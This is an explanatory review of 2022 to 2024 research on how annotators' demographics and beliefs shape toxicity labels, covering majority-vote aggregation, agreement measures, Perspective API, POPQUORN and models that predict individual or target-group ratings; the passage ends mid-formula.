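# How annotators' identities and beliefs shape AI labels: research from 2022 to 2024

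## How does a text get its toxicity label, and why ask who gave it?

Toxicity detection is the automatic identification of insulting, hateful or otherwise harmful text. News sites use it to sort reader comments, social media companies to find posts that may break their rules, and AI developers to filter the text that language models learn from. Most of these systems depend on annotators, people who read example texts and label them. Annotators are usually paid and often hired through an online crowdsourcing platform. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, then learns to reproduce their labels. Chatbots depend on annotators too, since reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

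Annotators often disagree about whether a text is toxic, and developers have usually treated the majority's label as the truth. Between 2022 and 2024, several studies measured how much this disagreement depends on who the annotators are and what they believe, including one by Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) and one by Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens (2023), who built the POPQUORN dataset. Three questions are easily confused here: whether groups of annotators differ on average, how well a person's identity predicts that person's rating, and whose judgement ought to count. Two groups can differ on average while most of their members overlap, so knowing the average difference helps little in predicting one person's rating. Measuring annotators' views also cannot by itself settle whose view a moderation system should follow.

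### From comment to label

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) described the whole process for one large dataset. The researchers, from the Wikimedia Foundation and Google's Jigsaw unit, wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only about 1% of a random sample contained an attack, too few to train a classifier well. So they added comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of the block. About 17% of those were attacks. The combined set held 115,737 comments.

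At least ten annotators read each comment and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. To qualify, they had to pass a ten-question test with answers set by the researchers, and more test questions appeared throughout the job. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 70%, which was roughly the worst 2%. They then combined each comment's ratings into a single label, a step called aggregation. If seven of ten annotators called a comment an attack, it was labeled "attack", the same label it would have received if all ten had agreed. The researchers trained the classifier on thousands of these labeled comments, then ran it on the full 63 million.

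Wulczyn and colleagues also tried keeping the split, so that the seven-to-three comment got a label of 0.7. Training on these shares improved every classifier design they tested. In the best one, the rank correlation between the predicted share and the real share rose from 0.59 to 0.68. That classifier even got slightly better at predicting the majority's verdict, rising from 95.9 to 96.6 on a standard accuracy scale that tops out at 100. A label of 0.7 still doesn't show who the other three annotators were, and later researchers modeled annotators individually to recover that information.

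### Why low agreement looked like error

Crowdsourcing attracts spam and inattention. If a developer pays several people to rate the same text and they mostly agree, that is some reassurance that they read it. The trouble is that people agree by luck as well, especially when nearly everything in the dataset is harmless, so researchers use measures that subtract the luck. One of the most common is Krippendorff's alpha:

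α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, each rate ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two ratings drawn at random from the twenty would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.095 using the unrounded probability, which means that Meg and Owen's agreement on 60% of the items is barely better than chance.

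The Wikipedia annotators reached an alpha of 0.45, which is far below 1, or perfect agreement, but which Wulczyn and colleagues considered in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. Alpha comes out the same whether Owen was clicking carelessly or recognised a slur that Meg had never heard. In a chapter on measuring agreement, Artstein notes that a single overall coefficient can hide where the variation comes from, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

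Developers nonetheless tended to take low agreement among annotators as a sign of bad work. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to confusion between two meanings of "bias". In statistics, annotators whose ratings are far from the average are biased by definition, but they aren't necessarily prejudiced, which is what "biased" means in ordinary speech. If an annotator belongs to the community a text is about and understands its context better than the others, the average may reflect the other annotators' prejudice. The paper cites a 2023 study by Kapania and colleagues in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

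Some disagreement is noise. Fleisig and colleagues accept that anyone who wants to preserve disagreement needs another way to catch careless annotators, such as including test items on which nobody could reasonably differ, or checking how fast people work. Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* that agreement measures are still widely used.

### What a majority vote does to a small group

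Suppose a group makes up 13% of the annotator pool, roughly the share of Black people in the US population, and each text goes to five annotators chosen at random. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is 0.87⁵, or 49.8%, so about half the texts are labeled without anyone from the group seeing them. The chance that three or more of the five belong to the group is 1.8%.

| Annotators from the group | Five per text | Ten per text |
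|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 24.8% |
| Some, but not a majority | 48.4% | 75.1% |
| A majority | 1.8% | 0.06% |

Hiring more annotators per text makes it more likely that at least one of them belongs to the group, but much less likely that the group's members can outvote the rest.

A minority can still change the result when everyone else is split, so the example also needs some hypothetical opinions. Suppose nine in ten members of the group find a text offensive, but only two in ten of everyone else do. A randomly chosen annotator then calls it offensive with probability 0.29. The chance of a majority for "offensive" is about 15% with five annotators and about 4% with ten. A text that nearly the whole group objects to will therefore usually enter the dataset as harmless, and paying for more annotators makes that more likely. This happens even if no annotator makes a mistake, because the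 vote measures the majority opinion of the pool.

Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, are disproportionately white and young, and that there is often no limit on how much one person can label. Just 18 people annotated the Gab Hate Corpus, a widely used set of 27,665 social media posts, with about three of them seeing each post. Randomly assigning posts to annotators can also give a classifier contradictory labels to train on, regardless of group size and even if every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two posts containing the same phrase can go to different sets of annotators, and that most of one set may object to the phrase while most of the other set does not.

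### Do small groups actually rate differently?

The way labels are combined matters only if groups of annotators label text differently, and researchers began studying such differences well before 2022. Waseem (2016) compared crowd workers with feminist and anti-racist activists and found that the two groups systematically disagreed about what counts as hate speech. The study was more about experience and expertise than demographics.

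Two 2019 papers drew attention to racial bias in toxicity datasets. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The likelihood that a tweet was in this dialect correlated with the label "offensive" in one popular Twitter dataset (0.42) and "abusive" in another (0.35). Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, a classifier trained on the first dataset flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

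The correlations may have another explanation. The creators of the first dataset found tweets by searching for terms from an online database of hate speech, which may have pulled in unusually harsh examples of the dialect. Sap and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it used the same tweets under different instructions. They asked annotators whether a tweet could be offensive to anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in the dialect averaged 0.55. When the instructions pointed out the dialect, or the author's likely race, the average fell to 0.44. When annotators were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the average fell less, from 0.33 to 0.25, and only the hint about race had a statistically significant effect. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, what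 annotators know about a speaker clearly changes the label. The experiment did not compare Black and white annotators, so it does not show whether the annotators' own identity matters.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) came closer to that. It measured how well each annotator's labels matched the majority's, using Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure much like alpha. Only one of its three datasets recorded demographics, and the 1,481 annotators of that dataset had judged whether texts were positive or negative, not whether they were toxic. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

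The racial gap is real but small. Agreement scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26 within each of the two groups, five times the difference between the groups' averages. Around a third of all annotators agreed very little with the majority, so race accounted for only a little of the disagreement with the majority label.

### Asking for an opinion or asking for a rule

Sap and colleagues got quite different answers when they asked whether a text was "offensive to you" and whether it was "offensive to anyone", which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. Building on this difference, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguished descriptive from prescriptive annotation, and the field has used these terms ever since. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their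 own view, as in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a written rule, whether or not they agree with it.

They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, split at random into three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which again runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

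| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed rules removed most of the disagreement, but a one-line definition removed none of it, apparently because people who get one fall back on their own opinion. Röttger and colleagues complain that the labels in most datasets are likewise neither a proper survey of beliefs nor a consistent application of one belief.

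The right instruction depends on what the dataset is for. A social media company enforcing its own policy needs annotators who apply that policy, and it can treat disagreement as a sign that someone misread the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. A researcher who wants to know how different people see hate speech needs annotators who give their own views, and can treat a low kappa as a result. A kappa of 0.78 shows only that annotators can follow a rule. As Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, the rule can still ignore marginalised people if they have no part in writing it.

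### Perspective API

The best-known system built on such labels is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It grew out of the work on Wikipedia comments. A website sends it a piece of text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) describe how sites use the scores to warn people before they post, to put the highest-scoring comments at the top of a moderator's queue, or to publish low-scoring comments with no human review. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day.

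Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The definition doesn't specify who that someone is, which matters because people judge toxicity differently. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed people content that Perspective had scored as 90% likely to be toxic, and only half of them agreed.

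Jigsaw will end the Perspective service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites lower demand for a standalone tool as AI has advanced and offers no direct help with migration. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and argue that researchers seriously harmed their work by relying on a tool they did not control. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, so scores from different years are not comparable. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Some AI developers had also filtered training text with Perspective, and researchers then used it to grade language models, so its errors affected both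 the training data and the test. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, while closed competitors have had no such scrutiny.

Sap and colleagues' 2019 paper reports that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless to speakers of African American English, at 95%. The people who labelled the training data are one possible cause, but not the only one. Jigsaw had already audited its labels for accuracy when users found that Perspective gave false alarms on comments that merely mentioned an identity. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that a second audit traced these false alarms to the mix of training comments: most of those that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the mention itself became a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw never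 documented its annotators' demographics, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot establish whether the over-flagging of dialect came from the annotators' identities, their instructions or the texts they saw.

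## Do annotators' identities and beliefs change their ratings, and by how much?

An annotator's beliefs about race strongly predict whether they will call an anti-Black post racist. Their race, gender and age seem to matter much less, and some published demographic effects are based on too few people to be reliable.

### 641 annotators, 15 posts

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) reports two studies with US workers on Mechanical Turk. In the larger one, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were, on a five-point scale. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were harmless and written in African American English, and five were harmless but contained swearwords, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

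They then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including support for free speech, traditional values and "language purism", the belief that there is one correct way to use English. The racist beliefs scale measured agreement with statements such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings for each kind of post and correlated the averages with that person's attitudes. A dash marks a correlation that was not significant.

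| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.528 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.467 | – | – |
| Conservatism | −0.441 | 0.076 (borderline) | 0.171 |
| Traditionalism | −0.237 | – | 0.252 |
| Language purism | −0.167 | – | 0.106 |

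Squaring a correlation gives the explained variance, the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for. Annotators' racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in their ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but only 0.8% of the variation in their ratings of posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues report both findings in one sentence of their abstract, though the first is about forty times larger by this measure.

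Race had less effect than beliefs. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average and white annotators rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly on how racist the posts were. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find African American English more offensive, but the estimated gap between the groups was 0.14 standard deviations and not significant. With only about 83 Black annotators, the margin of error is roughly 0.23 either way, so a large difference is unlikely but a small one is possible.

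Racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservatism and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm. Because these attitudes overlap so heavily, correlating each one separately with the ratings can't show which is responsible. The strongest result is also a little circular. One of the anti-Black posts implied that white people miss out on government benefits, and one item on the racist beliefs scale was that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. People who share the view in a post will rarely call it racist, which makes the correlation less surprising, but a developer who hires them as annotators still gets different labels.

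### 173 annotators, 571 posts

With only five posts of each kind, the results could depend on which posts were chosen. The second study was closer to how developers build a real dataset. It had 571 posts, and each went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. In all, 173 people gave 3,171 ratings. Some people rated many more posts than others, so Sap and colleagues used a statistical model with an annotator intercept, a term that gives each person their own baseline, harsher or milder than average.

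Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a coefficient of −0.185, on a different scale from the correlations above). Conservatism no longer had a significant effect on ratings of these posts, but it did for posts in African American English, which more conservative annotators rated as both more offensive (0.143) and more racist (0.206). This effect may have been clearer than before because the posts in African American English could now also contain swearing and slurs. For posts with a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, the effect of conservatism on racism ratings rose to 0.465.

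Race had no significant effect on any kind of post, but only about 35 of the annotators were Black.

Sap and colleagues also used these ratings for a small test of Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, which they call a pilot. They split the annotators into those above and below the average on racist beliefs. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of the high group and 0.17 with those of the low group. This could mean that Perspective underrates anti-Black language much as people with racist beliefs do. But the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and it is one of 80 comparisons, some of which would look notable by chance. The difference could also arise if people low in racist beliefs rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist, because their ratings would then hardly vary and any classifier's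 scores would correlate weakly with them.

### POPQUORN

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) looked for effects of demographics across more ordinary material than the texts about race that Sap and colleagues chose. They recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments are, rating how polite emails are, rewriting emails to be more polite, and answering questions about a passage.

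For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated about 50 comments each on a five-point scale, which gave 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. Pei and Jurgens then estimated how far each group's ratings differed from a reference group's on the same comments:

- **Race:** compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher, white annotators 0.10 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.41 lower.
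- **Age:** compared with the youngest annotators, people aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 higher and people over 65 rated them 0.12 higher. Most groups between 25 and 54 came out lower than the youngest.
- **Gender:** women and men did not differ significantly (0.02 points). Non-binary annotators rated comments 0.24 lower than men.

Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, although people with more education rated emails as less polite.

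Pei and Jurgens warn that a classifier trained on white people's ratings may underestimate how offensive Black and Asian people find a comment. By the same reasoning, it would overestimate how offensive Hispanic people find it, and by a larger margin.

They were surprised to find no difference between men and women, since women in Sap and colleagues' larger study had rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* that women gave lower toxicity ratings than men in Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia data. Because the results differ across these three datasets, it would be rash to adjust a dataset for gender based on any one of them.

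### Did white annotators label Ruddit?

POPQUORN's Reddit comments came from an older dataset, Ruddit, so Pei and Jurgens could compare the new ratings with the old scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the Ruddit scores at 0.66, while Black and Asian annotators' averages correlated at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that Ruddit's annotators were probably white and that its labels may largely reflect white people's views.

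In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) had 725 people pick the most and least offensive comment from sets of four. The researchers recorded nothing about these annotators except that they lived in the US, so nobody can check directly whether the annotators' identities or beliefs changed their ratings. The resulting scores are very consistent. Each rests on 48 judgments, and when the researchers split the judgments in half at random, the two halves gave scores that correlated at 0.88.

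The POPQUORN averages are much noisier, and noise alone lowers a correlation. Each comment had about nine annotators. If the sample had the same racial mix as the country, around six of them were white and often only one, or none, was Black or Asian. The reliability of an average of *k* ratings is

*k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of a single rating. The correlation with an outside score shrinks with the square root of this reliability. POPQUORN's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 is a reasonable stand-in for ρ. Now suppose that Black, Asian and white annotators all agree with Ruddit equally well, and that an average of six people correlates with it at 0.66.

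| Annotators averaged | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation with Ruddit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

A correlation of about 0.4 is close to what one would expect from having one annotator instead of six, even if the groups' views didn't differ. Mechanical Turk's workers are disproportionately white, so Pei and Jurgens may well be right about who labeled Ruddit, but these correlations are poor evidence for it. A fairer test would be to randomly pick white annotators in the same small numbers as Black ones and recalculate the correlation.

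### 13,036 ratings are not 13,036 people

A more serious problem with POPQUORN's group differences is that Pei and Jurgens' model included a baseline for each comment, because some comments are more offensive than others, but not for each annotator. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (May 2026) reran the analysis with and without annotator baselines.

| Compared with Asian annotators | Without annotator intercepts | With annotator intercepts |
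|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | 0.183 (standard error 0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) |
| White annotators | −0.105 (0.038) | −0.099 (0.135) |
| Hispanic annotators | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) |

The estimates barely changed, but their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of those estimates, more than tripled. Every demographic effect in the model lost statistical significance, including those of age and non-binary gender.

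For example, an unusually harsh annotator might rate everything a point higher than other people do. The original model treats that person's 50 or so high ratings as separate pieces of evidence about, say, Black annotators in their sixties, when they are mostly one piece of evidence about one person. Having the same person rate another 50 comments would give a more precise estimate of that person's baseline, but would reveal very little about anyone else's.

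A standard formula gives a rough idea of the damage. If each person gives *n* ratings, and personal baselines account for a share ρ of the variation left after allowing for the comments, the variance of a group estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

The standard error for Black annotators grew by a factor of about 3.6, so the variance of the estimate grew by a factor of about 13. With 50 ratings per person, that implies a correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.24 between ratings from the same person. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings provided as much information as about 1,000 independent ratings, or about four per person.

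The gap between Black and Asian annotators may still exist even though it loses significance when the model includes annotator intercepts. Its 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so Black annotators might rate comments anywhere from very slightly lower to half a point higher on average. A half-point difference would matter a great deal to a classifier. The sample is too small to settle the question, since 262 people with the country's racial mix would include roughly 34 Black and 16 Asian annotators. The estimated gap would need a sample of about 730 to reach significance.

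Using Asian annotators as the reference group makes the race results look weaker than they may be, because every comparison then depends on a very small group. The gap between Black and white annotators is larger, at about 0.29, and there were far more white annotators. The standard errors that Maurer and colleagues report suggest a standard error of roughly 0.11 for this gap, which would make it significant. Only refitting the model could confirm that, and picking one comparison out of many makes a chance result more likely.

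POPQUORN's politeness results come from the same kind of model, fitted to 25,042 ratings from 506 people, so they warrant the same caution. Sap and colleagues' two studies avoid this problem. In the first, each person contributed one average for each kind of post, so 641 people counted as 641 observations. The second study's model included annotator intercepts from the start.

### How much of a rating does identity explain?

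An effect can be real and still account for very little of the disagreement. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in ratings comes from "persona variables", meaning everything a dataset records about its annotators, from age to political views. Across ten sets of ratings they give a range of 1.4% to 10.6%, though one set, on whether everyday behavior is acceptable, came out at only 0.5%. Some of their results:

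| Ratings | Persona variables | The text itself | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues, mainly the 571-post study) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

The last column includes the effects of careless clicks and passing moods, but also of lasting differences between people that no questionnaire covered. For comparison, Hu and Collier found that similar variables explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

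Persona variables explain 4.5% of the variation in Sap and colleagues' data, while racist beliefs alone explained 33% in the 15-post study. These figures don't conflict because they measure different things.

The results differ partly because Hu and Collier tried to explain single ratings, which are very noisy, while Sap and colleagues explained each person's average over five posts, where much of the noise cancels out. Suppose that personal baselines make up 25% of the variation in single ratings of similar posts, that noise makes up the other 75%, and that one belief accounts for 10 of the 25 points. Averaging five ratings cuts the noise from 75 points to 15 and leaves the baselines unchanged, so the same belief now explains 10 points out of 40, or 25%. Hu and Collier's total also includes differences between texts, which no fact about an annotator could explain. Leaving those out raises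 the 4.5% to about 10%.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. In the 571-post study, racist beliefs lowered offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts (−0.131) and raised those of posts in African American English by almost the same amount (0.133, just short of significance). In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of post, a model that estimates one overall effect of racist beliefs would put it near zero. Hu and Collier's model estimates only overall effects, so it can't capture a belief that makes someone harsher on one kind of text and milder on another. They call the model a weak baseline, but because it assumes linear relationships and ignores interactions between the persona variables.

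Maurer and colleagues analyzed four datasets of harmful language, with intercepts for both annotators and texts, to test whether people's characteristics changed how they responded to particular features of a text. In POPQUORN, no characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but age and gender affected how annotators responded to certain features. The number of hateful words in a comment made little difference to how offensive young annotators found it, but it mattered more the older the annotator was. Men and women responded differently to comments that named people. In another dataset, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

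The effect of one characteristic can also depend on another. In one hate speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging the ratings by age alone would hide both differences.

If the effect of identity depends on the text, it should be clearest when people read about their own group. Goyal and colleagues tested this with three separate pools of US annotators: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and people who identified as neither. All three pools rated the same online comments, many of which mentioned the two groups. Annotators had to pass a qualifying test with set answers, but the researchers left out ambiguous comments about the two groups to avoid teaching anyone a "correct" view. They found that annotators' identity had a statistically significant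 effect on identity-related ratings. Such an effect could easily go undetected in POPQUORN, since most of its comments are not about any particular group.

These interactions are promising but less settled than the link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts. Maurer and colleagues tested hundreds of possible effects in each dataset, and at least one that passed their filter was an accident of sampling. Hindu annotators happened to receive more of the comments with slang and misspellings, and tended to rate those comments as not hateful. When the researchers split the annotators of one large international dataset into two similar halves and analyzed each separately, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

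## Can a model predict what the people targeted by a text would say?

A model can only partly predict what the people targeted by a text would say. It predicts an annotator's rating better when it has information about the annotator as well as the text, but a person's own past ratings usually help far more than their demographics. This limits how well a developer can find out what a group thinks of a text without asking its members. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) is the best-developed attempt.

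### Why ask the target group?

The target group of a text is the demographic group that it demeans, stereotypes or may otherwise harm. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of this group are usually well placed to judge whether the text is harmful. They are the people it would hurt, and they probably have the most experience of that kind of harm. If they object to a text that most annotators accepted, the majority may be wrong.

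The people hurt by a text aren't always the ones who understand it. Someone targeted by a coded insult may never have come across the code, while a researcher who studies extremist slang would recognize it at once without being harmed. Fleisig and colleagues claim only that members of a targeted group are "typically" good judges, and they accept that only some disagreement comes from annotators who know more or have more at stake.

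Predicting what the targeted people would say is harder when a text sets two groups against each other. If a post says that immigrants from a religious minority make the streets unsafe for gay people, both groups have a stake in it and may well disagree about it. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly on such texts. Their system pools the members of all the groups a text targets, so the larger group can again outvote the smaller one.

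Members of the same group also disagree with each other, so the system predicts each member's rating separately and estimates how much the ratings vary. When they vary a lot, a human moderator may need to look at the text more closely.

Predicting a group's opinion also risks tokenism, because a company could use the prediction as an excuse not to hire anyone from the group. Fleisig and colleagues reply that their model is no substitute for real representation. They suggest using it to find texts that need more ratings from a community, or decisions to hand over to that community. This advice is sensible, but predictions cost less than hiring people, and a company can easily ignore it.

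### Modeling annotators one at a time

The system builds on earlier work that predicted individual ratings. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a language model with a shared part that learns from everybody's labels and a separate output layer for each annotator that learns that person's habits. On seven yes-or-no tasks (one on hate speech and six on emotions), this model predicted the majority's label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. It also better indicated where annotators would disagree, which helps a developer decide when to ask a human.

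Someone still has to decide whose predicted ratings count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the person building the classifier decides by specifying a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the text and combines the results. It then repeats this with other juries of the same make-up.

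Eighteen moderators of online communities tried the method. Their juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

Fleisig and colleagues automated the choice of jury because they worried that a person choosing it might not recognize whom a text targets, or might favor jurors who share their own views.

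### One text, step by step

Take the post "Women are too emotional to run anything."

1. **Find the target group.** The first module uses GPT-2, an early language model, which Fleisig and colleagues trained further on posts with labeled target groups. It reads the post and writes "women". The program then searches the annotators' profiles for that group.
2. **Predict each rating.** The second module uses RoBERTa, another language model. It reads a description of an annotator's survey answers, a description of their demographics, and the post. The description might say that the reader has seen toxic comments, thinks they are frequently a problem, and is a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree. The module predicts her rating from 0 to 4.
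3. **Combine the two.** Suppose the predictions are 3.0 and 2.2 for two women and 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 for three men. The average for all five is 1.64, but the women's average is 2.6. The difference is a reason to check the label or send the post to a moderator.

The second step can fail even when the first succeeds, because the profiles record how important religion is to each annotator but not which religion they follow. For a post attacking Muslims, the program may correctly identify the target group but be unable to find the Muslim annotators. The first module also sometimes gives "racist" or "educated" as the target group, and there is much less reason to defer to the people a post insults when they are racists.

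### How large are the errors?

The ratings came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, for which Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the US through Mechanical Turk. The participants rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. Five people rated each comment, and each person typically rated 20.

The researchers deliberately included many contentious comments. Half had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range in which people had disagreed most in a pilot. Annotators disagreed to some extent on 85% of comments in the final dataset, so there was more disagreement for information about annotators to explain than in an ordinary sample.

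Fleisig and colleagues compared a model given only the text with one also given the annotators' demographics and survey answers. The figures are mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

| What the model predicted | Text only | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average of everyone who rated the text | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Variance among them | 1.16 | 0.78 |
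| One target-group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Target group's average | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance within the target group | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The extra information reduced every error by 16% to 33%. But the "target group's average" covers only members who were among a comment's five annotators. If a group makes up 13% of the pool, about three-quarters of the comments rated by any of its members are rated by exactly one. For those comments, the average is a single person's rating, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model predicts a whole group's view.

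The model's error was also uneven, at 0.37 for politically conservative annotators and 1.24 for liberal ones, so a developer relying on it would get a much less accurate picture of what liberals think.

Fleisig and colleagues tested the first module on 100 comments whose target groups they labeled by hand. The module named exactly the right groups for 58% of the comments and was at least partly right for 81%. A third of the groups it missed were racial. They don't report how often the complete system correctly identifies texts on which the target group and the majority disagree, although finding such texts is the system's main purpose.

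### Which facts about annotators helped?

Demographics alone reduced the error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and survey answers alone did just as well. No single attribute clearly beat the text-only model. The best were the annotator's race (0.88) and whether the annotator thinks toxic comments are a problem (0.87).

Most of the other single-attribute models did worse than the text-only one, with errors of up to 1.0. The models for gender, LGBT status, social media use and views on technology had identical errors on all three measures reported, which suggests that training failed and the models learned to ignore the text. So the worse result for gender probably doesn't mean that knowing someone's gender makes their rating harder to predict.

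The model had an error of 0.79 when it used race, social media use and the answer to the question about toxic comments, the same as when it used full demographics. A developer could therefore ask these three questions and avoid more intrusive ones, such as those about sexual orientation.

### Real groups and shuffled groups

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used the same source data and found no significant benefit from adding demographics to the model. They converted ratings from 5,002 annotators to "toxic" or "not toxic". They started with Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' design, which has an output layer for each annotator, and added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation.

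An extra layer can improve a model just by making it bigger. To rule this out, the researchers also trained versions with people shuffled into random groups of the same sizes. The real groups would have beaten the shuffled ones if demographics carried useful extra information, but they didn't. For women's ratings, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. None of the differences was significant for any group.

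The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its individual members. In Sap and colleagues' larger study, for example, Black annotators' ratings were on average 0.3 standard deviations higher than white annotators'. If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen Black annotator will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one only 58% of the time.

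A group average is still useful when nothing else is known about a person. To estimate how harsh an annotator is, a standard approach combines their own average with their group's:

estimate = *w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × group average

*w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

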